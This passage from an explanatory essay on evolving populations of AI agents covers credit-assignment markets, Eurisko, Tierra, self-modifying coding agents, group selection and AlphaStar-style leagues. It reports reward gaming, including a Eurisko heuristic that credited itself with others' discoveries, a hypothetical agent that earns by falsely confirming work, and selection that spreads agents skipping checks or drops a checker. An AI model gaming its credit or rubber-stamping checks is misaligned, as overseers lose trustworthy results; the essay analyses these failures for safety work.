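New agents can also add money to the system. In the Hayek machine, a parent pays its child's starting capital from its own wealth. In the published procedure for Economy of Minds, newcomers receive starting money that no parent pays for, which increases the total and is the kind of breach that Baum and Durdanovic found so damaging. Ignoring rent, a newcomer that starts with 100 units and overpays by 5 per task can transfer 95 units to other agents before it goes bankrupt on the twentieth task. The program cancels the other agents' gains from the twentieth task, but they keep their gains from the first 19. Economy of Minds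 still improved on its tasks, so this breach evidently didn't ruin it over short training runs. Rent removes money from the system and may help, but Qi and colleagues' tests of different rents and rewards don't isolate the effect of starting money.

Even when followed perfectly, Baum's rules of ownership and conservation can't correct a bad reward. At best, they ensure that agents earn their income by helping to produce whatever is rewarded. If the outside world pays for short answers when the designers want correct ones, the rules pass that payment back along the chain to every agent that helped produce short answers. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler make the general point in *Comparative Ecology* (1988) that members of a computational market evolve to satisfy whatever criteria the outside funder uses to hand out money.

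### The heuristic that credited itself

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford, produced a famous early parasite. The program's members were heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some dealt with a subject such as war games, and others created and judged heuristics. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that his earlier program, AM, had stalled because it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. He therefore made heuristics one of the subjects the new program explored.

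Each concept in Eurisko had a numerical worth of up to 1000 and a record of its creator. A heuristic's worth determined how much processing time it received. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, every creator slot initially contained Lenat's name, and the names of heuristics gradually replaced it as the program made its own concepts.

One early heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team couldn't tell why it scored so high until they watched it run. Whenever the program made a discovery of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the program raised H59's worth as if it had contributed.

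Lenat's remedy was to tune the judging heuristics by hand and put some of them on a protected level that the program couldn't modify. Miller and Drexler object that this stops parasites only if every heuristic that assigns worth is protected, and then the system can't improve its own judgement. They also expect that banning self-reward will lead heuristics to reward themselves indirectly. A heuristic that regularly gets high scores from another does better if it passes back some of the resources it gains, because this increases the influence of a favourable judge. They call this payment a kickback. Kickbacks were a prediction about evolving judges, but *Comparative Ecology* also reports Lenat's observation that in long runs Eurisko repeatedly found new ways to enter infinite loops.

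Their alternative is a conserved currency. Heuristics pay for processing time and for one another's services, so a loop of heuristics that reward each other runs out of money unless an outside heuristic supports it. Miller and Drexler concede that a productive heuristic may support a useless one without detecting it, and they rely on competition to make this less common.

Conservation alone wouldn't have stopped H59. If the program had divided a fixed royalty among the listed discoverers, H59 could still have taken a share from the real discoverers by adding its name to the list. Miller and Drexler's design prevents this with what is in effect an ownership rule, under which the creators of a heuristic agree on their shares in advance.

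### The parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990 to study evolution among self-copying computer programs. The programs shared a block of memory and took turns using the processor. A program could read and execute its neighbours' instructions but couldn't overwrite them. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest. Ray set no task, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

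He started with a single program of 80 instructions. Mutation soon produced a parasite of 45 instructions that lacked the code for copying. It used a neighbour's code to copy itself. Because it was shorter, it could reproduce faster. The parasites couldn't reproduce without hosts, so their numbers fell when hosts became scarce.

Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Programs that Ray called hyperparasites had a more aggressive defence. When a parasite tried to run a hyperparasite's copying code, the code used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyperparasite instead. This drove the parasites out. The programs that followed could reproduce only in cooperation with similar neighbours, which allowed still smaller cheats to intercept control as it passed between neighbours.

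In *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, Zaman (2014) used Avida, a later system of this kind, to study hosts and parasites that evolve against each other.

In Tierra, a population evolved defences that nobody designed. Those defences spread because they helped certain lineages multiply, and Ray gave the population no outside objective. In a population that has one, a successful defence could use up time or block useful cooperation. Baum and Durdanovic include Tierra among the systems without enforced property rights, which they say evolve complex behaviour but not accurate credit assignment.

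### Harm without a goal

H59 had no plan to deceive Lenat, and the 45-instruction parasite had no representation of its host's interests or its own. P does nothing. Each benefits because a rule for payment or copying happens to favour its behaviour. Words such as "cheat" and "kickback" describe only the effect on the accounts.

For safety purposes, this distinguishes parasites from sub-agents that pursue their own goals, which need a different explanation. An inspector who searches P for hostile intentions will find none, but P can still bankrupt an agent that the whole system depends on. A language-model agent can be a parasite in the same way. The fake checker's prompt might contain nothing worse than an instruction to confirm that the work is ready.

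A better test compares what an agent earns with what it contributes. Deleting the agent to measure its contribution can give the wrong answer. Without the fake checker, B would never wake up and the system would fail, so the checker would appear essential. Replacing the checker with a fixed message that says "checked" would show that the system does just as well without its judgement.

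## What selection spreads from one generation to the next

A parasite can replace more than one agent only through its copies. How much these copies change the population depends on what they inherit, how copying alters them, and how fast they replace other agents.

### Prompts rewritten by a model

In Economy of Minds, an offspring inherits a rewritten version of its parent's prompt. It doesn't inherit the parent's money or bid.

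When an agent goes bankrupt, whether from losses or from rent, the program randomly adds a variation on the richest agent's prompt, adds a corrected version of the bankrupt agent's prompt, or leaves the place empty. At regular intervals it also adds agents based on the richest or the poorest member. If the population falls below a minimum size, it adds variations on the original templates. Apart from those templates, only agents at the two ends of the wealth ranking reproduce, so even a useful agent leaves no offspring if it is always the second richest.

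The rule that every newcomer wins its first auction stops established agents from shutting out a better rival. It also gives a harmful newcomer control of at least one step before its balance reflects anything it has done.

Qi and colleagues trained their scientific population on 40 questions and counted 11 successes. Nine came from the lineage of derivation agents whose prompt grew from four instructions to eight. The first rewrite in this lineage followed a cosmology question on which treating three quantities as separate equations had worked better than manipulating one abstract object. The new prompt included an instruction to write out all the variables and equations, and the agent's descendants kept it. Later members of the lineage succeeded on questions about drug receptors, protein purification and nuclear magnetic resonance.

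Qi and colleagues do not claim that any particular instruction produced any particular answer. This was only one run. If the lineage took most of the turns for derivations, it would appear in most successes even if its new instructions made no difference.

### Weights and settings

Population based training passes on what a neural network has learned. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 networks at once on the same task. Each had its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In one version, the program repeats four steps:

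1. Each network trains for between one and ten million steps.
2. The program ranks the networks by their average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. Each network in the bottom fifth replaces its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top fifth.
4. It multiplies each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8 and goes back to training.

When one network copies another, the learned weights carry over intact but the settings change slightly, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008. On 15 tasks in a three-dimensional game environment, the best of 40 networks averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when the networks trained without copying one another. Copying both the weights and the settings helped more than copying either alone.

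Ten episodes is a small sample, so some networks reach the top fifth by luck. Jaderberg and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one network's lucky discovery quickly reaches the others. But copying transfers the whole network, so everything else in its weights spreads too, whether or not it helped. Biologists call this hitchhiking, when a trait becomes common because it happens to be inherited with a successful one.

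Frequent comparisons also favour quick gains, because a setting that would help only later has to survive every comparison before then. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Population based training is greedy. It copies whatever scores best at the moment, so it can finish with a worse network than a well-chosen schedule would produce.

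### Agent code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, made of a fixed language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. An agent produces a new one by reading the logs of its own attempts at benchmark problems, proposing a feature, and editing its code to add it. One feature let agents replace a chosen piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made them attempt a problem several times and pick the best solution.

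The new agent enters an archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. In the main experiment 51.3% of new agents could do so. No agent ever leaves the archive, so selection works entirely through unequal copying. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the fraction of benchmark problems the agent solves, n is the number of working children it has, and e is the constant 2.718. The first factor is 0.5 for an agent that solves half the problems and about 0.047 for one that solves a fifth. If neither has children, the better agent is about ten times as likely to be chosen to reproduce. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and it is almost as likely to be chosen as the weaker agent if that agent still has none.

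Over 80 rounds of copying, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The score reached only 39.7% when the program always copied the best agent, and 23.0% when it kept only the newest working agent. Twice in the final agent's ancestry, a child scored lower than its parent, and a rule that copied only the best agent would have ended the line there. One run takes about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only on another benchmark, Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

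Later systems change different parts of this scheme. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. An agent can therefore be a good parent even if its own score is mediocre, as long as its descendants do well.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure part of the code that agents can edit and pass on, so descendants can inherit a better way of making changes. On a test of predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, the median score rose from 0% to 71%, but it stayed at 0% when the researchers kept the change-making code fixed. The starting score was 0% because the answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from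 learning how to submit an answer. The rule for choosing parents remained fixed in the main experiments, and the researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passes information between lineages. The program selects two parents at a time and pools the records of their code changes and failed attempts. Each parent reads the whole pool before it edits its own code. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced a similar number of agents. Pooling lets a useful tool spread beyond the lineage where it first appeared, and a harmful tool could spread the same way.

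The agents in all of these code-editing systems work alone on complete tasks, so the results are evidence about inheritance in single evolving agents. They do not show how the same methods would affect specialists that depend on one another.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of inheritance mathematically. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, and the population adapts only as the better-adapted lineages grow. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. In Lamarckian evolution, offspring inherit what their parents learned, as they do in population based training, and the initial rarity no longer matters. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each agent also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. If learning is effective enough, the agent-directed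 form adapts fastest and the Darwinian form slowest.

If the test measures the wrong thing, though, generating more variants makes the agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour. Selection on real outcomes can correct the population, but this may take a long time. The model has only two actions, so it is better evidence for the ranking of the three mechanisms than for how fast any real system would change.

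### How fast a variant spreads

Whatever the offspring inherit, the same equation describes how a variant's share of the population changes. It is called the replicator equation, and its version for separate generations is:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

Variant i makes up a share pᵢ of the population, and pᵢ′ is its share one generation later. Its fitness, wᵢ, is the average number of copies each member leaves, counting the member itself if it survives. The population's average fitness is w̄. A variant's share grows when its fitness is above w̄ and shrinks when it is below.

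Suppose 1% of the agents in a large population do something harmful on 10% of their tasks, and the rest do so on 1%. The harmful variant leaves 20% more copies, perhaps because it saves time by skipping a check. If the ordinary agents have a fitness of 1, the variant's is 1.2 and the initial average is 1.002. After one generation the variant's share is 1% × 1.2 / 1.002, or about 1.2%. Repeating the calculation gives:

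| Generation | Share of the harmful variant | Average harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 27.9% | 3.5% |
| 25 | 49.1% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 93.7% | 9.4% |

After 25 generations the average harm rate has increased fivefold, although no agent has changed. Each still has a harm rate of either 1% or 10%, so retesting it would give the same result as before. Most of the increase comes late. Over the first ten generations the average rises by less than half a percentage point, which ordinary variation in test results could easily hide.

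The calculation assumes exact copying, constant fitness and a population large enough for chance to average out. In a population of 100, a 1% share is one agent. If the number of copies each member of its lineage leaves follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, the lineage dies out about 69% of the time. A small population may therefore lose a variant by chance, whether the variant is harmful or useful.

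Fitness may also change between generations, and then the average number of copies can be misleading. In Lo and Zhao's model, only one of the two actions succeeds in each generation, the same one for everyone. Suppose the first action succeeds 70% of the time, and each successful individual leaves two offspring. A lineage where 90% of members choose the first action leaves an average of 1.32 offspring per member, compared with 1.16 for a lineage where 70% do. Yet in the long run the first lineage shrinks by about 7% per generation, while the second grows by about 9%, because when the second action succeeds, the first lineage loses four fifths of its members and the second loses only two fifths. If a whole population of agents faces the same sudden changes in its tasks, the lineage with the best average may not be the one that lasts.

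### Selection and copying errors

The replicator equation tracks shares of exact copies. A language model that rewrites prompts doesn't make exact copies, so the average can change even if every agent leaves the same number of offspring. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait of interest, in this case an agent's harm rate, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. As before, w is the number of copies an agent leaves and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if agents with higher harm rates tend to leave more copies. In the second term, Δz is the average harm rate of an agent's offspring minus the agent's own. E is the average over all parents, and multiplying by w gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

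In the example, copying is exact, so the second term is zero. At the start, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.09, and the first term raises the average harm rate by only 0.018 percentage points per generation. When half the agents are harmful, it raises the rate by 0.41 points per generation, because variation among agents is greatest when the two types are equally common.

Suppose that rewriting makes prompts slightly more careful and lowers each offspring's harm rate by 0.1 points. At the start this outweighs selection, and the average harm rate falls by about 0.08 points per generation. If half the population were harmful, selection would outweigh the rewriting, and the average would rise by 0.31 points. A falling average therefore doesn't rule out selection for harm.

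Pilgrim and colleagues isolated the second term with neutral arithmetic markets, where deletion and copying were random, so the covariance would average to zero over many runs.

Neither equation requires the trait to cause the success. A harmful habit that spreads only because it is part of a lucky network produces the same positive covariance as a habit that gets copied because it saves time. To find out whether removing the habit would slow the lineage down, designers would have to change it and observe the result.

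### Selection between teams

A program can also copy or delete whole teams, which can reverse the result. Suppose there are two teams of ten agents, and some of the agents are grabbers. A grabber takes credit for its teammates' work and leaves 1.5 times as many copies as a teammate that isn't a grabber. The first team has two grabbers and the second has eight.

In the first team, the two grabbers contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3 units of offspring and the other eight agents contribute 8, so the grabbers' share rises from 20% to 3/11, or 27%. The same calculation for the second team gives 12/14, or 86%. The grabbers' share of the whole population then depends on how many places each team gets in the next generation.

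| | Grabbers before | Grabbers after | Equal places | Places by team result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cooperative team | 20% | 27% | 10 | 16 |
| Less cooperative team | 80% | 86% | 10 | 4 |
| Grabbers in the whole population | 50% | – | 56% | 39% |

When the more cooperative team gets 16 of the 20 places, grabbers become less common overall even though their share rises inside both teams. Moving places from one team to the other lowers the grabbers' share by 18 percentage points, while copying within the teams raises it by 7. The cooperative team needs at least 13 places for the grabbers' overall share to fall.

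Selection between teams has to continue after the first round. If the cooperative team took over the whole population and the program then selected only individuals, the share of grabbers would rise from 27% to 36%, 46% and 56% over the next three generations. Selection between teams also has an effect only while the teams differ.

Weng and colleagues' program selects agents individually, although the agents share experience as a group and the researchers call the group their unit of evolution. The program ranks each agent by its own test score and by how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by its closest neighbours. Pittsburgh-style classifier systems do select groups. Groups can also become units of selection without the designers choosing this, as self-supporting rings of agents in Economy of Minds would.

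### Muir's hens

Poultry breeders face this choice because hens in a shared cage can injure one another, so a hen's survival depends partly on its neighbours. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how the geneticist William Muir selected hens by group to improve survival and egg numbers. He housed each family, the offspring of one father, as a group in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's performance. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens in single-bird cages.

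These figures show a large improvement under selection by cage, but they include no individually selected hens for comparison. The comparison hens were unselected and lived alone. Without unselected hens in shared cages, it is also hard to say how much of the fall came from any change in conditions between generations.

Other experiments did compare group selection with individual selection. Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations, and Charles Goodnight selected *Arabidopsis* plants for leaf area. In both cases, group selection changed the trait and individual selection did not. Wade got this result even though he had put the beetles into groups at random.

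*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports a test in Japanese quail with limited access to food. Breeders selected one line only for the genes' effects on a bird's own weight, and a second line for those effects plus the effects on the weight of other birds in the group. Over 23 rounds of selection, the second line gained an average of 0.52 grams per hatch. The first line gained no weight, and its deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. Selecting only for a bird's own growth apparently favoured birds that held back the others. Each of the two estimates is only about twice its stated uncertainty, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

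The birds show that competition inside a group can cancel the benefit of choosing its best members. That lesson applies to software too, but the numbers from the birds don't. Muir's cage-mates were relatives, so keeping a successful cage preserved genes that many of its members shared, while a team of specialist agents may have little in common. The hens in a cage also all did the same job, but deleting one agent from a software team could remove the only one able to use a particular tool.

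In other ways, software suits team selection better than animals do. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists conditions under which group selection works best: small groups, close relatives, little movement between groups, and no survivors from groups that fail. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature to explain much cooperation. A programmer can impose most of them, and can copy an entire successful team exactly. But if the program moves the highest earners from a failed team into other teams, it breaks the last condition and may spread the grabbers that team selection was meant to remove.

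### Precise feedback or protection for teammates

If 20 agents are split into two teams, selecting individuals gives the program 20 scores, while selecting teams gives it two. Individual scores can identify which agent to copy, but they reward an agent that gains by harming its teammates. Team scores remove much of that reward because a team full of such agents does badly. But they also treat all members of a team alike, so the program copies idle agents in a successful team and deletes good agents in a failing one.

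Breeders can combine the two kinds of score. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes a formula by Jay Lush that weights an animal's own performance against its family's average. If inheritance explains little of the difference between animals, individual results are mostly noise, so the family average gets more weight. Lush's formula assumed that the animals did not affect one another, but Bruce Griffing later extended the theory by treating each animal's effect on its companions as a separate trait. To do the same for software agents, designers would have to estimate how much each agent raises or lowers its teammates' results, which is the credit assignment problem that the payments were supposed to solve.

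## How specialists arise and keep one another in place

If every type's fitness stays constant, then under the replicator equation the fittest type eventually takes over the whole population. The harmful variant in the earlier example kept its 20% advantage however common it became, so nothing stopped it from spreading. Several types can coexist only if each loses its advantage as it becomes common.

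### When a type earns less as it spreads

A limited supply of work can keep a mix of specialists stable. Suppose ten agents receive 100 jobs per generation, each worth one unit. Seventy jobs need a search of company filings and 30 need a web search, and agents of each type split their jobs equally. With nine filings agents and one web agent, each filings agent earns 7.8 units and the web agent earns 30, so web agents multiply. With seven filings agents and three web agents, every agent earns 10. If a filings agent then replaces a web agent, each filings agent's income falls to 8.75 and each web agent's rises to 15, so selection restores the balance. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence.

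Each kind of job is a niche. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets had only one niche, and an agent's pay didn't depend on how many others worked the same way, so the payments did nothing to limit the spread of a successful lineage.

Specialists in separate niches last only if trying to do every job makes an agent much worse at each one. In a large population with two kinds of job, where every specialist earns 10 units, a generalist that does both as well as the specialists do earns 20, and its descendants take over. If it wins only half a specialist's share of each kind of job, it earns 10, the same as a specialist. With four equally profitable niches, it would need only a quarter of a specialist's share in each to match them.

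Low bidders find it harder to survive in an auction than under equal sharing, because the highest bidder takes the whole turn. A second filings agent with a lower bid can survive only if its wake-up prompt activates it in some situations where the first agent doesn't bid.

### Methods that protect diversity

Some tasks have too few niches, and a small population can lose a useful rare type by chance. Designers can compensate by changing how the program compares members. Holland and Reitman did this in CS-1 by breeding the rules for each move separately.

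A more general method is fitness sharing, which divides each member's score by the number of similar members, including itself. If five nearly identical agents score 12 each, each one's score is reduced to 2.4. A different kind of agent that scores 4 keeps its full score and leaves more copies than any one of the five. A common version counts partial similarity as 1 − d/σ, where d is the distance between two members and σ is the distance at which they stop counting as similar. The designers have to choose how to measure that distance. Fitness sharing also lowers the scores of similar agents when the system could use five of the same kind.

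Quality-diversity archives keep the best member of each kind instead of the best members overall. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used one such archive, MAP-Elites, to evolve programs for the game Core War. The programs, called warriors, share one block of memory, and the last one running wins. Unlike Ray's programs in Tierra, warriors can overwrite one another's instructions.

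The archive is a grid whose axes measure how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses. Each cell holds at most one warrior. The program picks a warrior at random from the grid, has a language model rewrite it, and runs the new version in battles. The new version enters the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring warrior. A weak warrior can therefore survive in an unusual cell and later become the ancestor of a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single cell, so that only the best survived, the search produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

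Designers of language-model teams use similar methods. In *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues (2026) have a model called the architect write and combine prompts for specialists. The program groups the specialists by the similarity of their descriptions, then chooses a limited number by performance plus a bonus for the best one in each group, which in effect counts that specialist's score twice. Suppose two places are open to two physics specialists that score 0.8 and 0.7 and a medical specialist that scores 0.5. The physics pair totals 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.3, and the mixed pair totals 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.6, so the medical specialist gets a place. If it scored 0.3, the second physics specialist would get the place instead.

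This kind of diversity isn't yet a division of labour. The warriors in a MAP-Elites archive never work together. The architect decides how to combine Vu and colleagues' specialists, so they don't compete for turns.

### A generalist among the finance agents

Qi and colleagues tested whether a generalist would take over their finance population by adding an agent that could use all four tools. The other agents were the usual specialists, with one tool each. The generalist's lineage grew briefly around training tasks 11 and 12, then shrank to one agent and stayed at that size for the rest of the 30 tasks. Specialist types, including those for company filings and web search, each grew to about five to eight agents late in training.

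Qi and colleagues explain the result by comparing how the prompts changed. The generalist started with formatting rules for its tools and an instruction to search, retrieve details and then answer. Its later prompt also included instructions to:

- break the question into parts and cover every year in a trend;
- prefer company-wide totals to figures for one division;
- trace every number to the original tool output;
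- keep accounting definitions consistent and check the result before submitting it.

The filings specialist's new instructions covered a smaller set of mistakes, such as using the wrong company, type of filing or fiscal year. On this account, repeated failures made the specialist more precise, while each of the generalist's failures added another general caution. The generalist became safer but did not become the best agent for any particular step, and specialists often outbid it.

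This explanation fits the prompts, but the bidding rule could also be responsible. Every newcomer's opening bid is set just above its highest rival's, so each new copy of a rich specialist can outbid the generalist. A specialist that got rich from an early run of suitable questions could crowd out the generalist even if its prompt were no better. Bankruptcy should eventually remove copies that pay too much, but 30 tasks leave little time for that.

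Repeated runs with the questions in different orders would help separate the two explanations, but Qi and colleagues tested this on one benchmark and report no repeat runs. They also compare the number of agents of each type, which doesn't show whether a population with more specialists gave better answers.

The designers had also built the specialisation into the population. A filings agent could improve its prompt but could never acquire the web search tool. The test shows that specialists designed in advance can hold their places when a generalist arrives, but not that agents with access to every tool would divide the work among themselves.

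### How specialists come to depend on one another

In Economy of Minds, each agent's wake-up condition depends on what other agents have or haven't done, so a change in one agent can change when the others act. Qi and colleagues recorded the order in which agents acted in their scientific population, which had separate roles for background knowledge, planning, derivation, checking and writing the answer.

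Early in training, the group correctly answered a question about superconducting junctions in ten turns, using all five roles. The checking agent acted three times, each time right after a derivation. Later in training, the group answered a question about protein purification in three turns: planning, derivation and answer. The population still had checking and background agents, but none of them became active. By then the derivation agent's prompt included an instruction to check its own equations and constraints, and Qi and colleagues conclude that this left less for a separate checker to do.

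These were different questions, and the second may have needed less checking. A later question about a drug receptor again took ten turns and all five roles, so the group hadn't permanently settled on the short sequence. In the Cloudcast programming task, too, the number of turns depended on the state of the work. One episode took four turns when a single edit improved the program, and another took 22 while the agents tried one change after another.

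Even so, the recorded sequences suggest how a population could lose a safeguard. A checking agent that never wakes up earns nothing, and rent may bankrupt it. Test results wouldn't change, because the derivation agent still checks its own work. If a later rewrite dropped the derivation agent's instructions to do so, the population would have no checker to take over. Qi and colleagues don't report this sequence, but each step follows from the rules of the market.

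Agents also depend on one another for income. In the earlier two-step example, A's only income came from B. If the program deletes B and no other agent buys the prepared state, A loses the money it bids on every task and eventually goes bankrupt, even though it works as well as before. Deleting an agent, whether for losing money or as a safety measure, can therefore remove or reactivate other agents that nobody meant to change.

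### Specialists trained as opponents

Specialists can also improve an agent by beating it. DeepMind trained AlphaStar this way to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player chooses one of three races, gathers resources and builds an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a "league" of twelve neural networks in training and frozen copies of their earlier versions. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

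| Type | Number in training | Opponents | Starts again from the imitation-trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents and past players of every type | No |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents | Periodically |
| League exploiters | 6 | Past players of every type | Periodically |

All three types received the same basic reward (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and their specialist roles came from the choice of opponents. Main agents sometimes received an additional reward for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to training partners who help a friend by exposing his or her flaws, but the exploiters were not rewarded for helping. A main exploiter was rewarded for beating the current main agents, and its wins became useful because the main agents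 later trained against its frozen copies.

Main agents met difficult past opponents more often than easy ones. If x is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, the program chose that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With p = 1, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would receive about 7%, 36% and 57% of the games. The main agent therefore plays often against a rare strategy that reliably beats it, whereas it would hardly ever meet that strategy in a uniform draw from hundreds of players.

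In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues added the exploiters one type at a time. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 on the Elo scale, which was originally used for chess. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. With this total gain of 284 points, the main agents would be expected to win about 84% of games against those trained without exploiters. In the full experiment, the final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

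*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the method by giving exploiters specific goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses.

The league is better evidence about competition between specialists than about selection. The networks changed through reinforcement learning, and the program saved and reset them under its own rules. No exploiter gained a larger share of the league by leaving more descendants than its rivals.

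### Cycles with no best type

Vinyals and colleagues needed past opponents because StarCraft strategies can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Suppose 60% of a population plays rock, 30% scissors and 10% paper, and a player gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Paper averages 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, rock +0.2 and scissors −0.5, so paper grows fastest. When paper becomes common, scissors gains the advantage, then rock does again.

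This is also frequency dependence, but it can keep the population changing instead of holding it at a stable mix. The population's average score is always zero because every win is another member's loss. The newest successful type can beat most of its current rivals even if the population has not improved.

An agent that trains only against its current self can go around in such a cycle because it forgets its earlier strategies. In the small AlphaStar experiment, agents trained this way had a high rating of 1,519 but won an average of only 46% of games against their most difficult past version. Agents that split their games between current and past opponents won 71% on the same measure and had a slightly higher rating.

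Kumar and colleagues measured the same effect in Core War. In each round, they evolved a new warrior to defeat earlier champions, which no longer changed. They counted the sets of three champions that beat one another in a circle. Training against the last ten champions instead of only the most recent one produced 77% fewer such cycles.

### Arms races in hide-and-seek

In an arms race, each side's improvement creates a new problem for the other. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes one that OpenAI produced with simulated games of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Neither team received anything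 during the first 40% of each game, when the seekers couldn't move. Using the objects earned no reward.

| Training games so far (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
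| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the arms race to end when the hiders locked the ramps. But the seekers learned to ride boxes, which was possible only because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on the box it was holding. The game's designers had overlooked this, and the hiders then had to learn a defence against it.

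The reward was a poor measure of this progress. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Hiders also often fetched separate boxes when they built a shelter. All the agents in these runs shared the same network weights, so this division of labour came from their different positions in the game, not from inherited traits. As in the AlphaStar league, the agents changed by reinforcement learning, without selection.

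### Skill against rivals and skill at the task

An agent that beats its current rivals may have learned general skills or only how to beat those rivals. Baker and colleagues tested for general skills by retraining their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with untrained ones and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: returning to a starting point, locking boxes in the right order and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at keeping count of hidden boxes.

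The fifth task was to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder. The hiders had practised building shelters over hundreds of millions of games, but the hide-and-seek agents learned this task slightly more slowly than untrained agents and reached the same final score. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks stored each skill in a form that was hard to separate from the rest of the game. The agents may therefore have had a building skill that retraining couldn't easily reuse.

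Core War offers a more direct measure, because players have written many warriors by hand. Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9%. A team of the evolved warriors would match the 96.3% figure only if it could always send the right specialist, and the experiment included no mechanism for choosing one.

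Kumar and colleagues then ran the multi-round version from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, later champions defeated or tied a larger share of these opponents. One selected example, which was stronger than average, defeated 80.1% and defeated or tied 84.5%. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against each opponent, while their code remained as varied as before. This convergence in performance was weak and appeared only in the combined results of many runs.

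A changing series of opponents therefore produced more general warriors than a single fixed opponent did, at least within one game. But each run added one champion at a time to a line of ancestors that no longer changed. In a population where every member keeps changing, old rivals may disappear, and agents may lose the ability to beat them.

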